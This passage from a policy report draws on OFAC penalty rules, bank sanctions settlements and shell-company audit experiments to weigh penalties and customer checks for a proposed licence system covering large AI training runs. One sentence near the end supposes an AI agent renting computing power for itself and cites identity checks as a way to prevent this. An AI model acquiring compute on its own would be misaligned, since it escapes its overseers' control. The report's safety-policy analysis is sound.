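A report counts as voluntary only if OFAC receives it before or at the moment any government agency discovers the violation. It does not count if it is materially incomplete, or if another bank has blocked the same payment and reported it as the law requires. Banks complained that this excluded many honest reports. OFAC replied that the discount for voluntary reports exists to bring in cases it would not otherwise hear about.

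Under the law behind most sanctions programmes, the statutory maximum penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC set the dollar figure in January 2025, and it still applies. The government normally raises it every year for inflation, but a shutdown prevented officials from publishing the price data they needed for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. A separate law on foreign drug traffickers allows up to $1,876,699 per violation.

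The base amount rises in steps with the size of the transaction. For example, it is $1,000 for a transaction below $1,000, $10,000 for one from $1,000 up to $10,000, and $100,000 for one from $50,000 up to $100,000. Since OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022), the amount for transactions of $200,000 or more has followed the statutory figure, now $377,700.

### Forbidden payments worth $2 million

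Suppose the New York bank lets 40 payments of $50,000 each go through to the arms dealer, for a total of $2 million. The four base amounts are:

- Not egregious, reported: 40 × $25,000 = $1,000,000
- Not egregious, not reported: 40 × $100,000 = $4,000,000
- Egregious, reported: 40 × $188,850 = $7,554,000
- Egregious, not reported: 40 × $377,700 = $15,108,000

The highest amount is about 15 times the lowest. But because OFAC applies the method to each violation, the number of payments can affect the total penalty more than the bank's conduct does.

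| Case | One payment of $2 million | 40 payments of $50,000 | 2,000 payments of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, reported | $188,850 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Not egregious, not reported | $377,700 | $4 million | $20 million |
| Egregious, reported | $2 million | $7.6 million | $378 million |
| Egregious, not reported | $4 million | $15.1 million | $755 million |

The dealer receives $2 million in every column. A bank that carelessly lets through one large payment could pay a penalty of a fifth of the payment's value, while a bank that knowingly lets through 2,000 small payments could in theory pay almost 400 times their total.

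OFAC then adjusts the base amount using eleven factors listed in its guidelines, including the firm's compliance programme, the corrections it made afterwards, and whether the violation came immediately after a new listing. Substantial cooperation by a firm that did not report the violation voluntarily usually reduces the base amount by 25 to 40 percent, and a first violation in five years usually reduces it by up to 25 percent. A 40 percent reduction for cooperation would lower a $4 million base to $2.4 million. The factors can also raise the penalty, but never above the statutory maximum.

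Two smaller settlements from early 2026 had very different penalties per violation. TradeStation, a broker that served people in Iran, Syria and Crimea, paid $1,110,661 for 481 apparent violations, or about $2,300 each. OFAC treated its case as non-egregious and voluntarily reported. IMG Academy, a Florida sports school, had dealt with two listed people over tuition and other payments and had not reported this. It paid $1.72 million for 89 apparent violations, or about $19,000 each, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026).

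In the third case, an unnamed American paid $3,777,000 for helping to run four Syrian property companies, which OFAC (2026) counted as 20 apparent violations. OFAC considered the case egregious and unreported. The average of $188,850 per violation is exactly half the usual maximum, so OFAC seems to have halved the base amount. This case is closer to computing than the others because the violations were management services provided over four years, which OFAC still had to divide into separate violations.

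### Binance knew and continued

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Between August 2017 and October 2022, its software automatically matched trades between American customers and people in Iran, Syria, North Korea, Cuba and other sanctioned places. Binance held information showing where its customers were. OFAC found that senior managers knew about these trades and allowed them, while presenting the company to outsiders as compliant. Binance also encouraged customers to use virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location.

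In November 2023 Binance agreed to pay OFAC $968.6 million for about 1.67 million apparent violations, involving trades worth about $706 million. OFAC judged the case egregious and found that Binance had not voluntarily reported them. The payment was part of a settlement of about $4.3 billion with American agencies, under which Binance accepted outside monitors. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and spent four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

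At the 2023 maximum of $356,579 per violation, the base amount would have been almost $600 billion, far more than Binance could have paid. Binance settled for about $580 per violation. When violations number in the millions, the formula does little to determine the penalty, and OFAC and the firm negotiate the total instead.

### Bank of America in 2014 and 2026

Bank of America's October 2026 settlement is more typical because it involved mistakes rather than a plan to evade sanctions. The bank paid $11,662,930 for 475 apparent violations worth about $14.8 million, according to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 13, 2026* (2026).

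Most of the payments went through foreign banks that OFAC had blocked, mainly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bank of America's software routed each payment using an outside company's directory, which still included the blocked banks. The screening system flagged some of these payments, but analysts wrongly dismissed the alerts. Other alerts were removed automatically because they matched ones an analyst had cleared before. In a separate fault, the software gave low or medium priority to customers whose names and dates of birth exactly matched entries on the sanctions list.

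Bank of America learned in March 2022 that the directory contained blocked banks, but it did not determine how many payments were affected until OFAC demanded information in January 2025. It had voluntarily reported only 62 of the 475 apparent violations. OFAC treated the case as non-egregious but did not reduce the base penalty, because the bank's answers were slow and incomplete. If OFAC had put every violation in the most serious category, the base penalty would have been at least $179 million.

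The bank's anti-money-laundering failures cost it far more. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on the same day and credited $750 million of it to a fine from the bank's main regulator, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.

OFAC had already penalised Bank of America in 2014, when the bank paid about $16.6 million over payments worth roughly $91,000 for listed drug traffickers. OFAC judged 79 of these payments egregious because the bank had known of a fault in its screening tool and took more than two years to fix it, according to *Bank of America to pay $16.6 million to resolve U.S. sanctions violations*. The potential base penalty was more than $83 million (Law360's *3 Takeaways From BofA's $16.5M Settlement With OFAC* (2014)). For another 92 of the payments, worth about $62,600, OFAC calculated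 a base of only $701,000.

It is not clear exactly why OFAC considered the delay egregious in 2014 but not in 2026. One possible reason is that the bank tried several repairs in 2022 before finding one that mostly worked. A firm reading the two cases would still struggle to predict how long it could leave a known fault in place.

### Do fines change behaviour?

The best-known evidence that penalties change banks' behaviour comes from cash reporting. American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s, but many complied poorly. In February 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transfers to and from foreign banks. It was fined $500,000, or about 0.04 percent of the cash involved. Banks then began filing many more reports, reaching several million a year by the end of the decade. Some also came forward to admit their own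 failures.

If the fine caused this, it was a remarkably small sum for such an effect. Publicity probably mattered more than the money, since newspapers also reported that the bank had exempted companies linked to a local crime family from cash reporting. Other bank managers could see that prosecutors had started to take the rule seriously.

The case is weak evidence, however. Crocker National Bank was fined $2.25 million later in 1985 and Bank of America $4.75 million in early 1986. In October 1986 Congress made money laundering itself a crime and banned structuring. All of this affected every American bank at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of banks to compare them with. Filing a form is also an easy habit to change, and more reports do not necessarily mean less dirty money moved.

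Bank of America's later record is a reason for caution, because a large bank can pay OFAC $16.6 million without much difficulty and still leave another fault unrepaired. This too is a single case, and nobody knows how many violations the bank would have committed without the earlier penalty.

The Bank of Boston case suggests that regulators should bring a well-publicised case against a compute provider early, even over a small lapse, while there are still few providers and they are setting up their procedures. It is weak evidence that small fines would deter a provider that stands to earn millions from one customer.

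### Choosing a penalty base for compute

OFAC's method would produce odd results if a licensing law copied it. Suppose a provider carelessly hosts the $139 million run without a licence and does not report it. If the whole contract counts as one violation, the base amount is $377,700, about what the developer pays for nine and a half hours on the chips. If each of the 145 days counts separately, the base amount is $54.8 million. The law would do better to treat the run as one violation and increase the penalty with the size of the run.

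Basing a penalty on the size of a transaction requires a dollar value. A bank payment has a stated amount, but a training run may have no price. When a transaction has no clear value, OFAC's guidelines allow the agency to use the market value of the service, the benefit to the sanctioned party, or the benefit to the firm that broke the rules.

The table compares three possible bases for calculating the penalty for the same training run at three invented providers. The 3 percent figure comes from the EU's AI Act, which allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

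| Provider | Contract price | Cost of the run at market prices | 3 percent of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm with $2 billion in revenue | $139 million | $139 million | $60 million |
| Technology group with $300 billion in revenue, charging a developer it part-owns half price | $70 million | $139 million | $9 billion |
| New laboratory using its own chips, with no revenue | Nothing | $139 million | Nothing |

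The contract price is the closest equivalent to a payment's value, and an auditor can find it on an invoice. But a provider and a developer with close ties can set almost any price, and a company training its own model has no contract. A contract can also cover much more than the illegal training run. Renting the 20,000 chips for three years would cost about $1.05 billion, more than seven times the price of renting them for the 145 days of the run.

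Basing the penalty on the run's cost at market prices avoids these problems. The regulator would multiply the chip-hours by a published price, whoever owned the chips. The base would also grow each day the run continued, so a provider that discovered an unlicensed run would always have a reason to stop it. But computing gets cheaper, and if the price of an operation halved, so would the penalty for training the same model, although the model would be no less dangerous. The law could prevent this by setting a minimum amount for any run above the threshold.

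A fine set as a share of revenue is large enough to matter to a very large company, but it barely reflects the offence. In the example, the technology group would pay 150 times as much as the cloud firm for the same run, while the laboratory would pay nothing without a fixed minimum like the EU's. Revenue seems more useful for setting a maximum fine that takes account of what a company can afford.

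The cost of the run is probably the best base for the penalty, which officials could then adjust using OFAC's two questions. A careless provider might pay the full cost, or half if it reported the run itself. A provider that knew the run was unlicensed might pay twice the cost, or the full cost if it reported the run. The discount should be larger if the provider reports while the run is still going, because officials can then seal the model before anyone uses it.

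If the provider keeps 20 percent of the contract price as profit, it earns about $28 million from the run. With a one in four chance of being caught, it would have to expect a fine above roughly $111 million for breaking the law to lose money on average. A fine equal to the full cost of $139 million would be large enough, but the $54.8 million fine calculated by counting days would not. However, no fine could match the harm from a catastrophe, and a bankrupt provider would not pay it. For deliberate violations, the regulator should also be able to stop a provider from hosting large runs, much as New York suspended some of BNP Paribas's dollar clearing, and prosecutors should be able to charge the managers responsible.

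### Would providers refuse lawful customers?

Strict liability gives banks a reason to turn away people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a bank earns $30 from a $50,000 payment to a charity in a war zone, and would face a $100,000 penalty if the recipient turned out to be listed. If OFAC always discovered such payments, the bank would do better to refuse whenever the chance that the recipient was listed exceeded 0.03 percent. The bank could investigate, but an hour of an analyst's time would cost more than the fee. It may be cheapest to drop every customer who sends such payments, a practice known as de-risking. Most of the harm falls on the charity, since the bank loses only its $30 fee.

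A frontier training run is different because refusing it would lose the provider $28 million in profit. The provider can easily spend $100,000 on lawyers and investigators to check a doubtful customer. Even without an investigation, if the penalty equals the $139 million cost of the run, refusing is the better choice only when the chance of a violation is above 20 percent. Providers would therefore probably turn away a smaller share of their large customers than banks do of their risky ones.

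Whether it is worthwhile for a provider to refuse a risky customer depends on the market for chips. If chips are as scarce as in early 2026, the provider may find another tenant within five days and lose only $4.8 million in rent. Refusing then becomes worthwhile at a 3.5 percent chance of a violation, and a new company with unfamiliar investors could easily seem that risky.

Companies that use many chips for inference could also have trouble, because a provider that would be penalised for wrongly guessing whether a customer is training a model might demand a licence from them.

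As with resellers, lawmakers could limit strict liability to the steps a provider controls, including calculating the compute used, and apply the "reason to know" standard to anything a customer can hide, such as disguised training. This would reduce the pressure on providers to investigate, since they could complete the required steps and look no further.

The regulator could also offer a quick ruling on whether a particular job needs a licence. A provider that relied on the ruling would not be penalised unless its own data contradicted what the customer had told the regulator. A new customer could then get an answer from the regulator, which, unlike the provider, would not gain from renting the chips to somebody else.

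## How well bank screening works and what it costs

A heavy fine can lead a bank to buy better software, but it isn't evidence that the software keeps out people on sanctions lists. Lawmakers considering the bank model would want to know whether firms make the checks, and how much forbidden money and lawful business the checks stop. Most of the research is about money laundering, since few people have studied sanctions screening on its own.

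### Researchers who posed as customers

The best evidence on whether firms make the checks comes from *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted confidentiality and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 sellers of shell companies in 182 countries. Shell companies exist on paper but have no real business, and international standards require the sellers to ask for proof of the owner's identity. Of the sellers that replied, nearly half didn't ask for proper documents, and 22 percent asked for none.

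*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) found that firms were less careful when the customer offered to pay extra. A customer who looked corrupt got fewer replies, but also fewer requests for proper documents. Mentioning international law in the customer's email made no significant difference.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared firms' compliance across countries, using 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They also responded to reminders about the rules, perhaps because havens had been under outside pressure for years. FATF's ratings of countries were a poor guide to firms' behaviour, explaining less than 4 percent of the variation for the recommendation on company ownership and almost none for two others.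 This is another reason to test compute providers with planted orders.

For *Banking bad?* (2024), the same three researchers legally set up a dozen companies around the world and sent over 15,000 emails asking about 5,000 banks for a business account. Some companies came from low-risk places such as Australia, and others from places that suggested a risk of corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing, such as Bangladesh, the Seychelles and Pakistan. The revenues given in the emails ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. Banks that followed the rules should have been warier of the risky companies, while banks that put profit first might have favoured the companies with the highest revenues.

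Findley and colleagues found that banks were "moderately responsive to risk", though the effects were small, and that revenue made no difference. They suggest that large banks handle new customers by routine rather than assessing each one. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not ask for the owner's, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

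Only 22.7 percent of the emails to banks got a reply, according to a 2021 draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism*. The low reply rate makes the results harder to interpret, because a bank that didn't reply may have ignored a suspicious company on purpose or may never answer strangers. The researchers had sent harmless test questions beforehand, and about three-quarters of banks ignored those too, so much of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

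### Emails in the names of sanctioned Russians

The most relevant experiment is reported in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (2022). Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed law firms, accountants and company-formation agents to ask for shell companies and bank accounts. They left out banks because deceiving a bank can be a crime. Some emails used ordinary names from countries such as New Zealand. Others used the names of six sanctioned Russian officials with only the middle initial changed. A single internet search would have connected these names to the officials. The sanctions were named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian lawyer who died in a Moscow jail in 2009 after accusing officials of fraud.

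The researchers sent one round of emails in 2019 and 2020 and another in May 2022, three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The table shows the results for countries with Magnitsky sanctions.

| Response | Ordinary name, 2019–20 | Sanctioned name, 2019–20 | Ordinary name, 2022 | Sanctioned name, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 75.6% | 77.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Refusal | 13.0% | 13.6% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
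| Willing, with proof of identity | 6.9% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Willing, without proof | 4.1% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 3.3% |

Before the invasion, a sanctioned official was about as likely as anyone else to get an offer without showing a passport. By May 2022 the official was less than half as likely, although the law had not changed. The improvement came from firms that stopped replying to sanctioned names. Among firms that replied to a sanctioned name, the share willing to skip proof of identity was 19 percent in the first round and 21 percent in the second.

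Firms in countries without Magnitsky sanctions also became warier, which suggests that the war had more effect than the law. In 2022 the share of sanctioned names that got no reply was 16 percentage points higher than for ordinary names where the law applied, and 14 points higher where it didn't. Findley and colleagues still see some effect of the law, because offers without proof fell more clearly in the countries that had it.

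Even when few firms make offers without proof, a customer who can try many firms is likely to get one. Across all countries, about one email in 14 from a sanctioned name produced such an offer before the invasion, and one in 25 afterwards. UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) quotes Nielson as saying that emails "are cheap to send". If firms decide independently, someone who sent 100 emails would have a 98 percent chance of at least one such offer at the post-invasion rate.

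These experiments probably overstate how many listed people would end up with an account, because a bank that makes an offer by email might still screen the name before opening one. But real evaders can use a front man whose name is on no list, which the researchers didn't try.

### How much money the checks catch

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) is the best-known critique of the whole anti-money-laundering system. Pol estimated that the system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals, though he warned that the data were poor and the findings could not be definitive. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the calculation that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend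 $300 billion on compliance.

*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) reports other estimates of the intercepted share, ranging from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The share is uncertain partly because nobody can count the money that criminals successfully hide. A widely used estimate from 1998 puts laundering at 2 to 5 percent of world GDP, so the total alone could be wrong by a factor of two and a half.

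Banks can also stop dirty money without recovering any, by refusing an account or frightening a criminal away, so a low recovery rate doesn't mean that they miss 99.9 percent of it. If stricter checks raised launderers' fees from 5 to 10 percent of the money they handle, criminals laundering $3 trillion a year would pay another $150 billion, but the amount recovered might still be $3 billion.

However, when Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), they found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They blame weak supervision, repeated failures at major banks, and rich countries that haven't adopted parts of the system they pushed on others. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), the review also found that large fines barely affect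 banks' share prices and, if anything, raise them.

There is better evidence that banks' reports help investigators. In a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, more than 72 percent of staff at six law enforcement agencies had used such reports in investigations (GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering*, 2020). Fracassi and colleagues compared countries going through a FATF review with countries that weren't. The reviewed countries detected 31 percent more money laundering cases, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change within four years. The crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short to see an effect.

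People also disagree about what money-laundering controls are for. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, asks whether the problem is laundering itself or the crimes behind it. A system could catch many launderers without reducing the drug trade.

For sanctions, the share caught is even less certain. In March 2023 a task force of the US and its allies announced its members had frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. Nobody outside those Russians' circles knows how much they owned, or how much they had moved to relatives before the freeze.

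### Lawful customers who lose their banks

Banks protect themselves partly by dropping customers who might cause trouble. The number of correspondent banking relationships fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, according to researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. The decline was steeper in countries with weak government and poor controls on illicit money. A country that loses most of its correspondent banks may have to route its payments through more banks, at a higher price.

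In the United States, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that 40 of 86 surveyed banks that served money transmitters had closed at least one transmitter's account within three years over money-laundering concerns. Migrants often use these businesses to send money home. In another survey, GAO estimated that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border (plus or minus 11 points) had closed accounts for similar reasons. Some of those customers may well have been launderers, so the figures don't show how many closures were mistakes.

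Aid groups often work in places that banks avoid. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, a coalition of American nonprofits, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and some groups carried cash instead, which is more dangerous and harder to trace. The coalition campaigns on this issue, but the result is consistent with the UN's later decision to exempt humanitarian aid from its asset freezes.

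Banks tend to blame the rules and the fear of fines for this, while officials tend to say that the customers weren't profitable. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on the subject named profitability as the main factor. The two explanations overlap, because the cost of checking a customer can make it unprofitable. If an American bank earns $40,000 a year from the account of a bank in South Sudan and spends $50,000 on the checks, both the loss and the rules explain why it closes the account.

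Sanctions are easier to blame in the case of Iran. *Sanctions busting through tax havens* (2023) notes that banks would rather drop every Iranian customer than risk a violation. Gordon (2025) argues in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* that government policy and commercial decisions together cause such harm. This seems right, since a bank that refuses a lawful Iranian customer is responding to a penalty that a government designed.

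Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's trade fell by 3.7 percent in the four years after a FATF review, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent. This may be because slower payments hurt exporters, while better-run banks attract long-term investors.

### What compliance costs

The most quoted cost figures come from companies that sell compliance products. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $206.1 billion a year, based on a survey of 1,181 professionals. Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance* (2023), which LexisNexis commissioned, gives $59 billion for the United States and $2 billion for Canada, both scaled up from 160 respondents' answers. The source can easily be left out when others repeat such figures. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British think tank RUSI, mentions a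 cost of over $200 billion without naming a source in the same passage.

The official figures are much lower but cover only 11 American banks. GAO estimated that each spent between $14,000 and $21 million in 2018 on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering (GAO's *Fighting Money Laundering*). That was 0.4 to 2.4 percent of their operating expenses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020). Checks on a new customer cost an average of $15 per account, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*.

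The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If $59 billion were even 2.4 percent of American institutions' operating expenses, those expenses would total about $2.5 trillion, but insured US banks spent roughly $600 billion in 2023, excluding interest. Forrester's estimate covers other kinds of firms and more duties, which explains some of the difference, but it may still be too high.

Small banks pay proportionally more. *Weight of Compliance* (2026) cites average costs of 0.08 percent of assets at large banks and 0.83 percent at small ones, but this tenfold gap also comes from a LexisNexis survey. The gap was smaller in GAO's sample, where the largest banks spent 0.5 and 0.7 percent of operating expenses and the highest share at any bank was closer to four times that.

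Nobody seems to have a reliable total for the cost of sanctions screening alone. The US Treasury is planning a cost survey that will start with businesses such as money transmitters (Orrick, 2026). The survey includes questions about OFAC's sanctions rules (Mayer Brown, 2025), so it may eventually help separate sanctions costs from other compliance costs.

### A few dozen developers instead of millions of customers

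Suppose 30 developers in the world can pay for the $139 million training run in the earlier examples, and ten companies can host it. Several of the problems banks have with screening would then be smaller for compute providers.

An evader would have far fewer firms to try. If each of ten providers had the same 4 percent chance of making an improper offer as the firms in 2022, the chance of at least one improper offer would be about 34 percent, compared with 98 percent for 100 firms. A 34 percent chance is still too high, but a regulator can inspect ten providers closely.

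Each check could also be much more thorough. If a provider spent the same share of its revenue from the training run on checks as the banks GAO studied spent of their operating expenses, it would have between $560,000 and $3.3 million to check that one customer, compared with $15 for a new bank account. It could visit the developer's offices and interview the investors. A visit would usually confirm that the customer was a real legal entity, which Egan and Heim wanted providers to check, partly so that an AI agent couldn't rent computing power for itself.

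Wrongful refusals would also affect fewer people under compute licence checks than under bank screening. A refused developer can appeal in its own name, while a family that stops receiving money from abroad may never learn which bank made the decision.

But people in a small population are also more likely to know each other, and staff tend to trust customers they know. A 2011 review by Britain's financial regulator, which Findley and colleagues cite, found that more than half the banks it examined had not made the extra checks required for high-risk customers. Some staff explained that the customers were "very nice". In frontier AI, where the same engineers move between a handful of companies, a provider's staff could easily skip a check on a developer founded by their former colleagues.

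Each customer of a compute provider also has more bargaining power than a bank customer. A bank with a million customers loses very little by closing one account, whereas a provider with three frontier customers could lose a third of that business by refusing one. The decision would probably reach the board, but that doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since directors were involved in the violations in many of the bank cases that Nazzari and Reuter reviewed.

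The largest difference is in what a single miss can do. A sanctions system that stops half of an arms dealer's payments still makes business harder for the dealer. If a licence system stops nine dangerous training runs and misses the tenth, its developer has a finished model, which others can copy if the weights leak. Suppose developers attempt five unlicensed runs a year and providers catch each with the same probability:

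| Share of unlicensed runs caught | Chance of missing at least one in a year | Chance of missing at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% |

Catching 99 percent of forbidden payments would be very good for a bank, but a compute provider with the same success rate would have about a two in five chance of missing at least one unlicensed training run within a decade. Better detection might also lower that chance by discouraging attempts, though the banking research offers little support for counting on this.

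The best-supported benefit of bank checks is that they help investigators, but that help would also be worth less with AI training licences. Police can use a bank's report to arrest a launderer months after the money has moved. A compute provider's records could likewise show who trained an unlicensed model, but the model would already exist by then.
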